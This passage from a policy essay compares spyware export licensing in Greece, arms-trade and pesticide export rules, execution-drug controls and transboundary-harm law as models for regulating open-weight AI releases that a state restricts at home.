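In April the Supreme Court prosecutor, Konstantinos Tzavellas, refused to reopen the case, ruling that the trial had produced no new evidence. He repeated an earlier finding that no Greek state agency was involved with Predator. He also found no concrete evidence that anyone had distributed it after December 9, 2022, according to To Vima. In November another prosecutor shelved the case again after a complaint by a serving intelligence officer (Ta Nea).

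The official account is hard to reconcile with Dilian's. He says the technology was sold only to governments (The Straits Times, *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages*, 2026), and in July he claimed in a court document that he had lawfully sold Predator to Greek state authorities (Skai). If he sold only to governments and no Greek agency was involved, a foreign government must have hacked the head of the Greek army. Nobody seems to be arguing that, and it is more likely that Dilian, the prosecutors or both are wrong about who the customer was.

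Victims in Greece have other legal options. Eight of them are suing Intellexa and 13 individuals for €1 million each, and the journalist Thanasis Koukakis has taken his case to the European Court of Human Rights, according to Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026).

The convictions, however, were for hacking, not for the export licences. The MPs complain that investigators never questioned the official who signed those licences, even as a witness. So the prosecution, though limited, protected people in Greece, while anyone the Malagasy or Sudanese buyers spied on has had no comparable hearing.

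### The EU's rules for surveillance exports

The Greek ministry issued its November 2021 licences two months after the EU's stricter dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, took effect. The regulation covers products with both civilian and military or security uses.

Products designed to break into devices were already on the EU's control list, so exporters needed a licence for them. The new regulation also requires a licence for other cyber-surveillance products if the authorities have warned the exporter that the products may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If the exporter's own checks reveal such a risk, it has to tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

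The regulation leaves licensing to national officials, and it failed at that step in Greece. The Greek MPs say the ministry's inquiry found that staff had ignored the regulation's human-rights provisions altogether. A draft of the European Parliament's report on spyware, quoted by IrpiMedia, called some EU countries attractive as an export hub because they enforce the rules weakly. The final report (European Parliament, 2023) describes exports to undemocratic regimes "in blatant violation of EU export rules".

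In June 2023 Parliament passed a resolution, by 411 votes to 97, asking Greece to repeal any licences that broke EU rules (European Parliament), but it had no power to force Greece to do so. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found that attackers had used Pegasus to hack the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a member of the committee behind the inquiry, at least three times between October 2022 and March 2023 (Satter, 2026, *Researchers say EU lawmaker who investigated surveillance was hacked by Israeli spyware*).

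The regulation also requires the Commission to publish yearly figures on licences and refusals for cyber-surveillance products. These figures depend on national records. In October 2022, Homo Digitalis asked the Greek ministry how many dual-use licences it had approved and refused, and for which countries, but got no answer. Even complete totals would not show the main problem in Greece, because a licence that officials sign the same day counts the same as one they study for months.

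DFRLab's *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024), an Atlantic Council study of the spyware market, recommends publishing and auditing the licences. If Greece had done that, outsiders might have learned about the Madagascar licence from the ministry a year before journalists reported it.

### American purchases, sanctions and owners

The United States has tried to influence vendors through its own purchasing. Executive Order 14093, which President Biden signed in March 2023, barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a significant security risk to the government or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government. A vendor whose customers spied on Americans or on dissidents could lose the US government as a customer. But the order didn't ban all spyware, and it didn't directly affect sales by Israeli or Greek companies to other buyers.

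The order's effect depends on how strictly officials apply it. In September 2024 the immigration agency ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, another Israeli vendor. The Biden administration paused the contract to check whether it complied with the order, and the Trump administration let it go ahead in August 2025.

The prospect of American business may also have affected who owns the vendors. An American private equity firm bought Paragon in late 2024. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors had taken control of it, and said it would remain under Israeli regulation. David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, became its chairman in November. New owners who want to sell to US agencies have a reason to avoid customers who would embarrass Washington. They can also lobby Washington to relax its rules.

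In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned two people and five companies tied to Intellexa, according to The Record's *Greek prosecutor says government played no role in civil society spyware infections*. DFRLab's *Markets Matter* (2024) calls this the first use of sanctions against a spyware vendor, and describes sanctions as particularly useful against individuals who work through many companies in different countries. Sanctions on a founder still apply if he moves his company from Cyprus to Greece.

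Sanctions are also easy to reverse. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted them from three people linked to Intellexa, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from the company. One was Sara Hamou, Dilian's business partner. The Athens court convicted her two months later for conduct in 2020 and 2021.

### A voluntary code

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to get governments, companies and researchers to agree on limits for commercial hacking tools. More than 20 governments backed its code of practice for states when it came out in April 2025. The code recommends that states control exports, use such tools lawfully and under oversight, and consider a vendor's record before buying.

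The code isn't binding, and Israel, the largest exporter, did not sign the declaration that began the process. The code's best chance of changing anything is probably through government purchasing, because a government can refuse to buy from a vendor without the agreement of the vendor's home state. It is unclear whether any government has refused a vendor because of the code.

### What changed vendors' behaviour

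The American blacklisting of NSO is the measure most likely to have worked. It threatened the company's survival, and Israel, which licensed the export of NSO's Pegasus spyware, soon shortened its list of approved buyers. The blacklisting did much less to reduce demand for spyware, and some buyers turned to Predator, a rival product.

The investigation in Cyprus, by contrast, pushed a vendor to another country but did not stop it. The Greek ban may have done the same. Even if Tzavellas is right that nobody distributed Predator in Greece after December 2022, customers elsewhere kept using it.

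Recorded Future saw activity from Intellexa's Predator spyware drop after the company was sanctioned and Predator's servers were publicly exposed, then found new servers within months. Customers had not given up the product, but Intellexa had to spend money on hiding it. The effect of the sanctions is hard to separate from that of the exposure.

The more effective measures were those a vendor couldn't escape by moving. NSO needed American technology and investors wherever it was based. The EU regulation applied in all the member states, but a vendor could still avoid strict controls by moving, as with the Cypriot investigation, because it could look for the member state with the least careful licensing office.

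Until they publish a model's weights, AI developers may be easier to pressure in this way than spyware vendors, because they need many advanced chips and usually want customers in rich countries.

### Cutting off a customer

Spyware depends on its vendor after the sale. Apple and Google keep fixing the flaws it exploits, so a customer who stops getting updates soon has a product that no longer works. This is why the lapse of the Saudi licence had such a quick effect. This dependence also lets a state or vendor correct a bad decision.

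Vendors have used that power to cut off customers. NSO did so in the Uganda case, and Paragon stopped supplying Italy in 2025 after the hacking of an Italian journalist's phone became public, although Italy says the two sides ended the contract together.

These cut-offs tend to come only after researchers or technology companies have found the victims, and they can't retrieve messages a customer has already copied. The vendor also loses a customer each time. But the cut-offs do prevent further harm through the vendor's product.

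The same connection can worry buyers. On December 2, 2026, Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO had full access to what Poland's previous government collected with Pegasus, including from his own communications. Starks (2026) writes in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* that NSO has long denied having such access. Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's internal documents show the company running part of the infrastructure and monitoring customers' systems. Polish investigators found that NSO had kept technical access, but they couldn't tell whether it had looked at intercepted data, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Poland questions Israeli spyware security, expands cooperation with Turkey*.

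Hosted AI has the same advantage and the same drawback, and open weights have neither.

| | Licensed spyware | Hosted AI model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the supplier know who the users are? | Yes, they are under contract | Usually, through their accounts | No |
| Can it see what they do? | Vendors deny it, but investigators have found technical access | Yes | No |
| Can it cut one of them off? | Yes | Yes | No |
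| Can it protect chosen countries? | Yes, by blocking their phone numbers | Partly, by filtering requests | Only until users remove the safeguard |
| When can the state change its mind? | Whenever a licence comes up for renewal, or sooner | At any time, if the law allows | Before publication |

If the Greek ministry had discovered in 2022 that a customer was using Predator against journalists, it could have revoked the licence and Intellexa could have stopped the updates. If a ministry had licensed the publication of a model's weights just as carelessly, it could not have undone the release by revoking the licence.

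## Arms exports and goods banned at home

Governments have detailed rules for deciding which arms exports to allow. Officials look at who is buying a weapon and what the buyer will probably do with it, but they don't have to consider whether their own country lets its people own the same weapon. A smaller body of law covers products, such as pesticides, that a country bans at home but still sells abroad. Trade lawyers call these domestically prohibited goods. Under these laws the home ban does matter, though it often only obliges the exporting country to warn the importing one.

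### The Arms Trade Treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013. It covers eight categories of conventional weapons, from battle tanks and warships to small arms. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's edition, *Arms Trade Treaty* (2015), sets out a two-stage decision.

Under Article 6, a government may not authorise a transfer at all if:

- it would violate a UN Security Council measure, such as an arms embargo;
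- it would violate the exporting state's obligations under other treaties;
- the government knows at the time that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes.

If none of these applies, Article 7 requires the government to assess the risks before it authorises the export. It has to consider whether the weapons would undermine peace and security, and whether someone could use them for terrorism, organised crime, or serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. It must also consider steps that would reduce those risks, such as a joint programme with the buyer. If an "overriding risk" remains, it has to refuse the export.

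The treaty doesn't define "overriding", so a government can accept that a risk is serious and still decide that something else outweighs it. If new information appears after the government has granted a licence, the treaty only encourages it to reconsider.

Neither article mentions the exporter's own gun laws. The preamble treats those laws as a separate matter, reaffirming each state's right to regulate arms "exclusively within its territory". Many exporters aren't bound by the treaty. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Russia never signed, though China joined in 2020. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by a Stockholm research institute, found that membership was still growing slowly and that many members were not filing required reports.

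### The EU's eight criteria

EU governments have agreed on a longer test for military exports. They revised it in April 2025, and the current wording is in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025).

| Criterion | What officials consider | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. International obligations | Embargoes, arms control treaties, the Arms Trade Treaty | Refuse if the export is inconsistent with them |
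| 2. Human rights and humanitarian law | The destination's record, and how it might use the item | Refuse if there is a clear risk of repression or serious violations |
| 3. Conflict inside the destination | Tensions and armed conflicts | Refuse if the export would provoke, prolong or aggravate them |
| 4. Regional peace | Territorial claims, likelihood of war | Refuse if there is a clear risk of aggressive use |
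| 5. Security of EU states and allies | Possible use against their forces | Take it into account |
| 6. The buyer's conduct | Terrorism, alliances, respect for international law | Take it into account |
| 7. Diversion | Whether the item might reach someone else | Take it into account |
| 8. The destination's economy | Whether the purchase would seriously hamper development | Take it into account |

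The fifth criterion covers much of the return share in the earlier formula, which is the part of the foreign harm that comes back to the exporter. A purely self-interested state would care about little else. Yet EU governments only have to take this criterion into account, while the second criterion, which protects people in the buying country, can require them to refuse an export. The rules therefore make EU governments consider harm to foreigners for its own sake.

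How much they do so in practice is up to each government. The Council of the European Union's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025), written for licensing officials, calls individual judgement essential and says that member states are fully entitled to their own interpretations.

The Council of the European Union also requires officials to have reliable knowledge of how the buyer will use the goods before granting a licence. This usually comes from an end-user certificate, which names the buyer, describes the goods and states their purpose. Nobody could fill in such a certificate for a model posted online.

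### The Wassenaar lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, is a group of 42 states, not including China, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use technologies to control. Members apply export controls to everything on the lists and report to each other twice a year on arms transfers and some dual-use transfers. But the Arrangement's *About Us* describes the decision to allow or refuse an export as each state's "sole responsibility". The commitments are political, and no court enforces them.

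Every change to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists needs consensus. SIPRI reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions, so the EU and a growing number of states adopted the proposed controls on their own. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2025) nonetheless announced updated lists in December 2025.

The lists exempt software "in the public domain", which means software that anyone may pass on without restriction. They could cover a dangerous model while it was private, but weights that a developer had already published would probably be exempt, so the lists would be poorly suited to controlling open release.

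### Chinese rifles for American civilians

Nearly every arms exporter sells weapons that its own civilians can't own. Britain bars the public from owning machine guns but lets companies sell them to foreign armies. This isn't asymmetric in the relevant sense, because the British army has machine guns too, and the state treats civilians abroad the same way it treats civilians at home.

A better example is the semi-automatic versions of military rifles that Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms company, sold to the American public through ordinary gun shops in the late 1980s and early 1990s. China allowed hardly any of its own civilians to own such weapons. The rifles were equally dangerous in both countries, and the Chinese government could have stopped the sales because it owned the company. All three conditions for an asymmetric policy therefore hold, though Beijing may have restricted guns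 at home partly to keep political control.

The United States, the importing country, ended the trade in 1994, when President Clinton banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition while renewing China's trade privileges. The Arms Trade Treaty would probably not have stopped the sales if it had existed, since the United States was under no embargo and its government had approved the imports. Customs officers cannot turn back a model that Americans download from a foreign site, as they can a shipment of guns.

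### Drones and a very narrow ban

China has also urged limits on autonomous weapons while its companies sell drones they advertise as autonomous. In April 2018, at UN talks in Geneva, its delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including for lethal strikes. One such drone was the Blowfish A2, a small armed helicopter made by Ziyan.

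In its position paper of April 2018, China described the weapons it condemned very narrowly. They would be lethal, operate without any human intervention from start to finish, be impossible to switch off, attack regardless of conditions or targets, and teach themselves abilities beyond what people expected. Few armies would want to buy such a weapon. A drone that picks its own targets but can be switched off doesn't fit the description, so China can export it without contradicting its stated position.

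The sales also don't amount to an asymmetric policy. China has not barred its own forces from using such drones, and its proposed ban on their use would have applied equally to every country. It is unclear how much autonomy the exported drones have, because the evidence is mostly advertising. China would come much closer to an asymmetric policy if it forbade its army to let drones choose human targets but let Ziyan sell drones for that purpose.

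### What inspectors find

Some exporting states check what happens to their weapons. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers arms that companies sell abroad. Officials confirm before shipment that the buyer exists and the order is real, or visit afterwards to see whether the buyer has the goods and is keeping to the terms.

In the 2025 fiscal year, officials started more than 390 defence export checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the department's annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. They judged 27% of the closed cases unfavourable. The year before, the share was more than a third, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

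| Leading cause of an unfavourable result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 55 |
| Derogatory information or an unreliable foreign party | 29 |
| No confirmation of the order or receipt of the goods | 20 |
| No confirmation that the foreign party exists | 9 |
| No secure storage | 5 |

These add up to 118, but 27% of 350 is only about 95, so some cases must have had more than one cause. More than half involved somebody who wouldn't cooperate.

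Officials choose cases partly with a watch list of about 295,000 names, so they check suspicious deals more often than ordinary ones. An unfavourable result may also mean only that they couldn't confirm something. The results therefore don't show that buyers divert a quarter of American arms exports. The checks are also better at showing who has a weapon than how they used it. An inspector can find a rifle in the right armoury without learning whether soldiers used it on protesters the month before.

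The United States has also had trouble acting on what it finds. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined arms that the government itself supplies to foreign partners. As of February 2025, the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents that could have violated the terms of those transfers, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO found that the State Department couldn't show it had decided whether most of the known incidents met the legal test for reporting, a problem that more inspections wouldn't fix.

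European governments rely more on the decision before the sale. Under the EU guidance, visits after delivery complement that decision and always need the importing state's agreement.

### Pesticides that Europe bans and exports

The EU's trade in banned pesticides is the largest well-documented example of a government restricting a product at home because it is dangerous but letting companies sell it abroad. *EU banned pesticide trade expands despite promises to end it* (2025), by Greenpeace's journalism unit Unearthed, reports on nearly 2,000 export notices that Unearthed obtained with the Swiss group Public Eye. In 2024, companies notified authorities of plans to export about 122,000 tonnes of pesticides containing 75 chemicals banned on EU farms, up from 81,600 tonnes and 41 chemicals in 2018. Britain accounted for nearly 40% of the 2018 tonnage, so planned exports from the remaining members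 more than doubled.

Companies estimate these figures before the first shipment of the year, and one large exporter told Unearthed that it had shipped far less than it was authorised to. Most of the figures also include the weight of the whole product, not just the banned ingredient.

The rise doesn't necessarily mean that foreign farmers are using more European pesticides. The EU banned dozens of chemicals between the two years, and any that companies were already exporting then entered the count. The fungicide mancozeb, for example, was legal in the EU until the end of 2020, so a tonne sold to Vietnam would count in 2024 but not in 2018. Similarly, an AI policy would become asymmetric if a government restricted a model at home that its developer was already offering abroad, even if foreigners received nothing new.

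About 58% of the 2024 tonnage was going to low- and middle-income countries. One product was cyanamide, which growers in warm climates spray on vines and fruit trees to make the buds open earlier. The EU has banned this use since 2008 because of clear signs that it can harm people, particularly the workers who spray it. Its German manufacturer, Alzchem, notified authorities that it planned to export 6,700 tonnes in 2024, some of it to South Africa. Alzchem says its local partners train users and that it supplies free protective equipment. A South African farmworker told Unearthed that she had sprayed the chemical for four years without training, and that she got a rash even in protective clothing.

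The pesticide companies argue that a European ban doesn't show that a product is unsafe elsewhere. The United States, Canada and Japan have approved many of the same chemicals, and Syngenta, a Swiss-based manufacturer, says each country should make its own decisions. This argument is somewhat persuasive for chemicals that the EU banned to protect its bees or groundwater, since conditions and crops differ. A country losing its harvest to a fungus might reasonably accept a risk that Europe doesn't need to take. The argument is much weaker for chemicals that endanger the people who spray them, who are probably at greater risk where training is poor and inspectors are few.

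The policy meets all three conditions more clearly than Greece's spyware licences did. Foreigners get the same chemicals, the EU bans most of them because of the harm they do, and it could ban the exports. Officials can't claim ignorance either, because the European Chemicals Agency handles every notice.

foodwatch's *EU Commission abandons ban on exports of non-approved pesticides* (2026) points out that some of the harm returns to Europe as residues in imported food. The EU has partly addressed this with a law that will keep out food with more than the lowest detectable traces of two insecticides dangerous to bees, thiamethoxam and clothianidin. It justified the law by citing the threat to pollinators worldwide, yet companies could still notify about 4,600 tonnes of products containing the two insecticides for export in 2024.

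### The promise of an EU-wide ban

In 2020 the European Commission promised to stop companies from making hazardous chemicals for export if the EU had banned them, but it never proposed a law to do so. In June 2026 it told the Danish outlet Danwatch that a ban by the EU alone might push importing countries "to buy the same or worse chemical pesticides" from other suppliers, and would penalise a European industry that was already struggling. PAN Europe's *European Commission backtracks on promise to end EU exports* reproduces the full statement, in which the Commission proposes to work with importing countries and improve the existing consent procedures instead.

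Campaigners in the End Toxic Pesticide Trade Coalition reply in *Delivering the European Commission's commitment to end the export of EU-banned pesticides* (2026). They cite a study the coalition commissioned, which found that an export ban would not threaten jobs, and a legal opinion that world trade rules permit one. They also complain that the Commission hasn't published its impact assessment. Without that assessment, it is hard to judge whether the Commission has evidence that buyers would switch to worse products or is only assuming they would.

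### France's ban and its exceptions

France acted without waiting for the Commission. Since January 1, 2022, French law has prohibited the production and export of pesticides containing ingredients that the EU bans. The immediate fall was large, from 28,479 tonnes that exporters notified in 2021 to 7,475 tonnes that the authorities approved from January to September 2022, according to Unearthed's *France still exporting prohibited pesticides, despite landmark ban* (2022).

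Companies kept exporting through three gaps:

- **Undiluted ingredients.** The law covered finished pesticides but not the pure chemicals, which buyers could mix into finished products abroad.
- **Expired approvals.** A decree of March 2022 exempted chemicals whose EU approval had simply run out. France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, annulled it in March 2024.
- **Goods kept elsewhere.** French companies could sell products that were made and stored in other EU countries, where French law didn't apply.

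Unearthed's *Loopholes in France's pesticide export ban allow growing shipments of toxic chemicals* reports that France approved the export of 7,294 tonnes of banned pesticides in 2023, 62% of it undiluted. Undiluted pesticide makes a greater weight of finished product, so the fall in tonnage since 2021 overstates what the ban achieved. The American company Corteva had approval to export 3,044 tonnes of pure picoxystrobin, enough to make more than 15,000 tonnes of its best-selling fungicide. That is over half the weight of everything French exporters notified in 2021, though some of the 2021 total may have been undiluted too.

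Some exports moved to Germany. Syngenta's export notifications from France fell from 1,941 tonnes in 2021 to 4.6 tonnes in the first nine months of 2022, when it began notifying exports of some of the same chemicals from Germany. In 2018 it had planned to ship a weedkiller containing atrazine from France to Ukraine, Sudan and Azerbaijan, and in 2022 it notified exports of 880 tonnes of the product from Germany to the same three countries. The French exports of that weedkiller had already stopped by 2021, so the company may have been preparing for the ban or acting for another reason.

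It is less clear that production moved. An export notice records the country from which a product leaves the EU, and the product may have crossed several borders to get there. A Dutch official told Unearthed that the Netherlands' figures were high mainly because of the port of Rotterdam, and that the factories might be elsewhere.

France has since closed the largest gap. A law of August 2025 prohibits making, storing or moving the pure ingredients from January 1, 2026. *Respect de la loi interdisant la production en France de pesticides interdits* (Batho, 2026), a parliamentary question from the deputy whose amendment led to the ban, quotes its wording. The ban covers ingredients that the EU has formally refused to approve or renew on health or environmental grounds, so an ingredient whose approval expired without such a refusal may still be allowed. Another amendment, tabled in the Assemblée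 nationale in 2026, describes the French ban as incomplete.

Belgium brought in its own ban in 2025, and Switzerland has barred exports of five especially toxic pesticides since 2021. Among importers, Tunisia, Mexico and the Palestinian Authority refuse pesticides that the producing country forbids, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Imports and exports*. This spares them from testing each chemical themselves, but it works only if the producing country has already banned the product.

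### Prior informed consent, step by step

The main international safeguard is the Rotterdam Convention, which governments adopted in 1998 and which took effect in 2004. Its central procedure is prior informed consent, under which a hazardous export goes ahead only after the importing state has learned of the hazard and agreed. For a chemical that one country has banned, it works as follows:

1. The country tells the convention's secretariat about the ban within 90 days of its taking effect.
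2. Once countries in at least two regions of the world have reported bans or severe restrictions, a committee of experts reviews the evidence.
3. If the committee recommends it, all the member states decide whether to put the chemical on the convention's list. They have to agree by consensus.
4. The secretariat sends every member a document describing the hazards and the reasons for the bans.
5. Each member has nine months to answer that it accepts imports, refuses them, or accepts them on conditions. A country that refuses must also stop making the chemical for its own use and stop buying it from anyone else, so that it can't use the procedure to protect local producers.
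6. The secretariat circulates the answers, and exporting states have to make their companies obey them.

If a country doesn't answer, exporters generally may not ship the chemical there unless that country has already registered it, has used it before without banning it, or gives explicit consent.

Most of the world's pesticides are not on the convention's list. Listing requires consensus, so a few countries can keep a chemical off, as they have done with white asbestos since 2006. For a chemical that only the exporting country has banned, the convention requires only that the exporting government give notice, and the shipment can go ahead without anyone's agreement. The government sends the notice before the first shipment and again each year, and repeats it if nobody acknowledges receipt within 30 days.

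The EU applies the convention through Regulation 649/2012. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending and correcting Regulation (EU) No 649/2012* (2026) updated that regulation's lists in June. The regulation requires explicit consent for more chemicals than the convention does, though others need only a notice. BASF, the EU's largest exporter of banned pesticides, considers these rules sufficient.

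Even real consent gives limited protection, because the government that agrees may have no laboratory to test the product and no inspectors to see how farmers use it. It may also be under pressure from large landowners who want the product, and the workers who spray it have no say in the decision. Several UN human rights experts have said the trade's effects are "externalised" on the most vulnerable, according to a joint statement by campaign groups, *NGOs and Trade Unions Demand the End of EU's Production, Export* (2025).

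Still, under the procedure, the country that knows most about the danger warns the importing state, which wouldn't happen under an asymmetric AI policy. Giving a similar warning about a model would be easy, but obtaining consent to an open-weight release would require a different procedure.

### Carter's order

The United States tried a broader approach and dropped it almost at once. In 1977 its consumer safety regulator banned children's pyjamas treated with Tris, a flame retardant that appeared to cause cancer. Companies began exporting their unsold stock, and the regulator banned those exports in 1978. The affair led the Carter administration to spend more than two years working out a general policy on hazardous exports.

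President Carter signed the result, Executive Order 12264, on January 15, 1981, five days before he left office. For most products that the United States banned or severely restricted, the order directed agencies to improve their notices to importing countries and publish an annual summary of American bans. But for a very small number of extremely hazardous substances, exporters would need a licence, which the government could refuse.

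President Reagan revoked the order on February 17, after 33 days, with an order of his own called *Federal Exports and Excessive Regulation*. Some narrower duties survived because Congress had put them into law. One requires foreign buyers of pesticides not registered in the United States to sign a statement acknowledging this.

Carter's order was modest, since it left most of the trade alone. But it would have imposed costs on many American industries to benefit people who couldn't vote in the United States, and the next president could cancel it with a signature.

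### Torture equipment and execution drugs

The EU had more success with a much narrower trade. Regulation 1236/2005, which applied from July 2006, prohibits the export of goods that have no practical use except execution or torture, such as gallows, guillotines and electric chairs, whoever the buyer is and whatever the buyer promises. The ban also covers imports. Later amendments added spiked batons and stopped companies from advertising the banned goods or showing them at trade fairs. Exporters need a licence for goods on a second list, which have legitimate uses but could also be used for torture, such as certain chemical sprays.

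The rules became important to American prisons in 2010, when a shortage of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental interrupted executions by lethal injection. Arizona bought some from a small wholesaler that operated out of a driving school in west London, and used it in an execution that October. Campaigners asked the British government to control exports of the drug. The business secretary, Vince Cable, refused at first, partly because he doubted that a control would prevent any execution, but he changed his mind in late November.

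In December 2011 the EU began requiring a licence to export thiopental and similar drugs. It couldn't ban the exports outright because hospitals use the drugs, so officials must refuse a licence if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the drug might be used for an execution. Later changes made it simpler to export the drugs to countries that have abolished the death penalty. Approval therefore depends on the buyer, as it does under arms rules, but the control rests on a principle that EU countries apply to themselves, since none of them allows executions.

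Manufacturers also restricted supply. In July 2011 the Danish company Lundbeck, which made another drug that American states had begun using in executions, changed its distribution system to keep the drug away from prisons.

The EU largely ended its own part in the trade, but Cable's doubts were reasonable. American states bought drugs from small pharmacies that mix them to order and switched to other sedatives, and Alabama began using nitrogen gas in January 2024. Executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016. The drug shortage probably contributed, but courts were also handing down far fewer death sentences. Executions have since risen.

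Three things made the rules achievable. There were few sellers, and the British one that supplied Arizona was tiny. The trade earned sellers very little, and a company like Lundbeck stood to lose more from damage to its reputation than from giving up the sales. Europeans also largely agreed on the moral question, since every EU country had already abolished the death penalty and signed treaties against torture. That agreement is weaker elsewhere. When the UN General Assembly decided in 2019 to study common standards for the trade, 81 countries voted in favour, 20 voted against and 44 abstained.

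Banned pesticides have none of these advantages. Companies in at least a dozen EU countries export them, BASF alone gave notice of plans to export 33,600 tonnes in 2024, and respected regulators disagree about which ones are too dangerous. Like these pesticides, powerful AI models are valuable and their risks are disputed, although far fewer companies can build them. They can also do a great deal of good or harm depending on who has them, as thiopental can. The EU could manage that risk by having officials examine each buyer, which works for a drug shipped in numbered boxes and for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

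## Rules that could close the gap

Licensing rules for arms and pesticides depend on officials knowing where a shipment is going. Nobody knows where weights posted online will go, so a rule against asymmetric release has to prevent publication or penalize the state that allows it. At least five kinds of rule might do this.

To compare the rules, suppose a state's testers find that a new model can shut down hospital networks. The state limits the model at home to vetted security firms, and the developer asks to publish the weights for the rest of the world. If the state agrees, it gains 2.3 units and foreigners lose a net 16.5, using the invented values from earlier.

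| Rule | Who acts | What changes for the releasing state | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is banned at home may not be released abroad | The releasing state | It gives up the 2.3 units | It lifts the home ban instead |
| Release abroad needs a risk assessment | Its licensing office | Officials have to look at harm to foreigners | The office approves everything |
| Other states get notice and may object | The releasing state and its importers | Warned countries suffer less harm, so less of it returns | One state's yes reaches every state |
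| States must not let others use their territory to do harm abroad | Injured states and courts | It may owe compensation | No court has jurisdiction, or the link to the harm is too weak |
| Importing states respond with bans, labels or sanctions | Importing states | It loses foreign business | The weights are already public |

### No release abroad of what is banned at home

Under one possible rule, if a state restricted a model because it was dangerous, the developer couldn't publish the weights or offer foreigners easier access than people get at home. A state could adopt this rule on its own, as France did for pesticides, or under a treaty. The rule could still allow some foreign access. If vetted firms at home can use the hospital-hacking model, a vetted firm in Nairobi should be able to apply on the same terms.

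But a state can also comply by lifting its home ban. In the earlier formula, this is equivalent to 100% leakage and raises the total loss from release from 3.7 units to 8.5. A state that gains 6 units from foreign release would therefore keep the ban and extend it abroad, but one that gains 9 would do better to release the model everywhere. Foreigners would then be no safer than before, and the state's own public would lose its protection.

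Governments already face pressure in that direction from people who see safety rules as a handicap in the AI race. Abiri cites a ten-year moratorium on state-level AI regulation, which the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but which never became law.

A government could also avoid the rule by not testing the model. It has less reason to look for dangers if finding one would make its companies lose their foreign customers.

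A treaty could close both escape routes by listing capabilities that nobody may publish, regardless of domestic law. But states would have to agree on the list, which is much harder than asking each one to apply its own standards consistently.

### A risk assessment before release

One rule would have a licensing office assess the harm a model could do abroad before allowing its release, much as the Arms Trade Treaty requires for weapons exports. For open weights, officials would have to assume that anyone might get the model and that some users would remove its safeguards.

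An assessment does not reduce the state's gain, so it works only if it changes what officials care about. The change might not have to be large. If officials gave foreigners' net loss of 16.5 units just 14% of the weight they give their own country's gains and losses, it would outweigh the state's gain of 2.3 units, and they would refuse the export.

The assessment would also leave a record. Once officials have written down that a model can shut down hospitals, the government can't claim it overlooked the risk.

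The rule fails if officials approve exports without a real review, as they apparently did with Greece's spyware licences. Even a careful office can approve a dangerous release if the legal test is as vague as the "overriding risk" test in the arms treaty. A better test would require officials to refuse a release abroad whenever they would refuse it at home for the same risk.

### Notice and consent

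Consent works for chemicals because each country can refuse its own imports, and it could work for hosted AI too. If Brazil accepted the hospital-hacking model and Kenya refused it, the developer could open the service to Brazilians and block most Kenyans.

If Brazil consented to an open-weight release, the file would go online and people in Kenya could download it minutes later, so Kenya's refusal would have almost no effect.

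This gets worse as the number of states grows, because if one government's approval is enough, the most permissive government decides for everyone. Suppose each of the other 192 UN members independently has only a 1% chance of agreeing to a release. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99<sup>192</sup>, or about 85%.

Requiring unanimity has the opposite problem, because a single government could deny a useful model to the rest. Even if each of 192 states were independently 99% likely to agree, the chance that all of them would is only about 15%. States could let a majority decide, or let any third of them block a release, but some would still get a model they had refused or lose one they wanted.

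Requiring notice without granting a veto is more modest and more practical. Suppose a warning gives foreign hospitals time to fix their systems, and the harm abroad falls from 30 units to 20. Less harm then comes back to the releasing state, so its net gain rises from 2.3 to 2.8. Even a selfish state might accept this rule, as long as the delay reduced that gain by less than half a unit.

But the warning has to be specific enough to help, and a government that receives it could pass the details to its own hackers instead of its hospitals. Many hospitals would also lack the money or staff to fix anything in time.

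### The duty not to let one's territory harm others

International law already has a general duty that might apply. It grew out of disputes such as the one over a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State in the 1920s and 1930s. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and set limits on future emissions.

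The Corfu Channel case added a test of knowledge. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them, and it had not warned the ships. The court said states have a general obligation not to knowingly let their territory be used to violate the rights of other states.

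In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, turned these ideas into a procedure. Its articles on transboundary harm cover lawful activities that risk significant harm in other countries, including those with a small chance of disaster. The state where the activity takes place should:

- require prior authorisation, based on an assessment of the possible harm;
- notify the states likely to be affected, and wait up to six months for their reply before deciding;
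- consult them on prevention, though it may go ahead if they can't agree;
- give foreigners at risk the same access to its courts as its own people.

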